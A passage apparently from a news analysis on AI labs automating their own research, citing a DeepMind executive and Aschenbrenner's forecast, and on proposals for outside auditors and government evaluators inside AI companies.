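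That could happen quickly. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a mostly automated lab covers the next few years, so the evidence from 2026 cannot refute it.

Some current measures would give more outsiders access to AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to the newsletter Transformer. On-site evaluators could give engineers the direct contact with government that Harris and Harris recommend, even if no national project begins.
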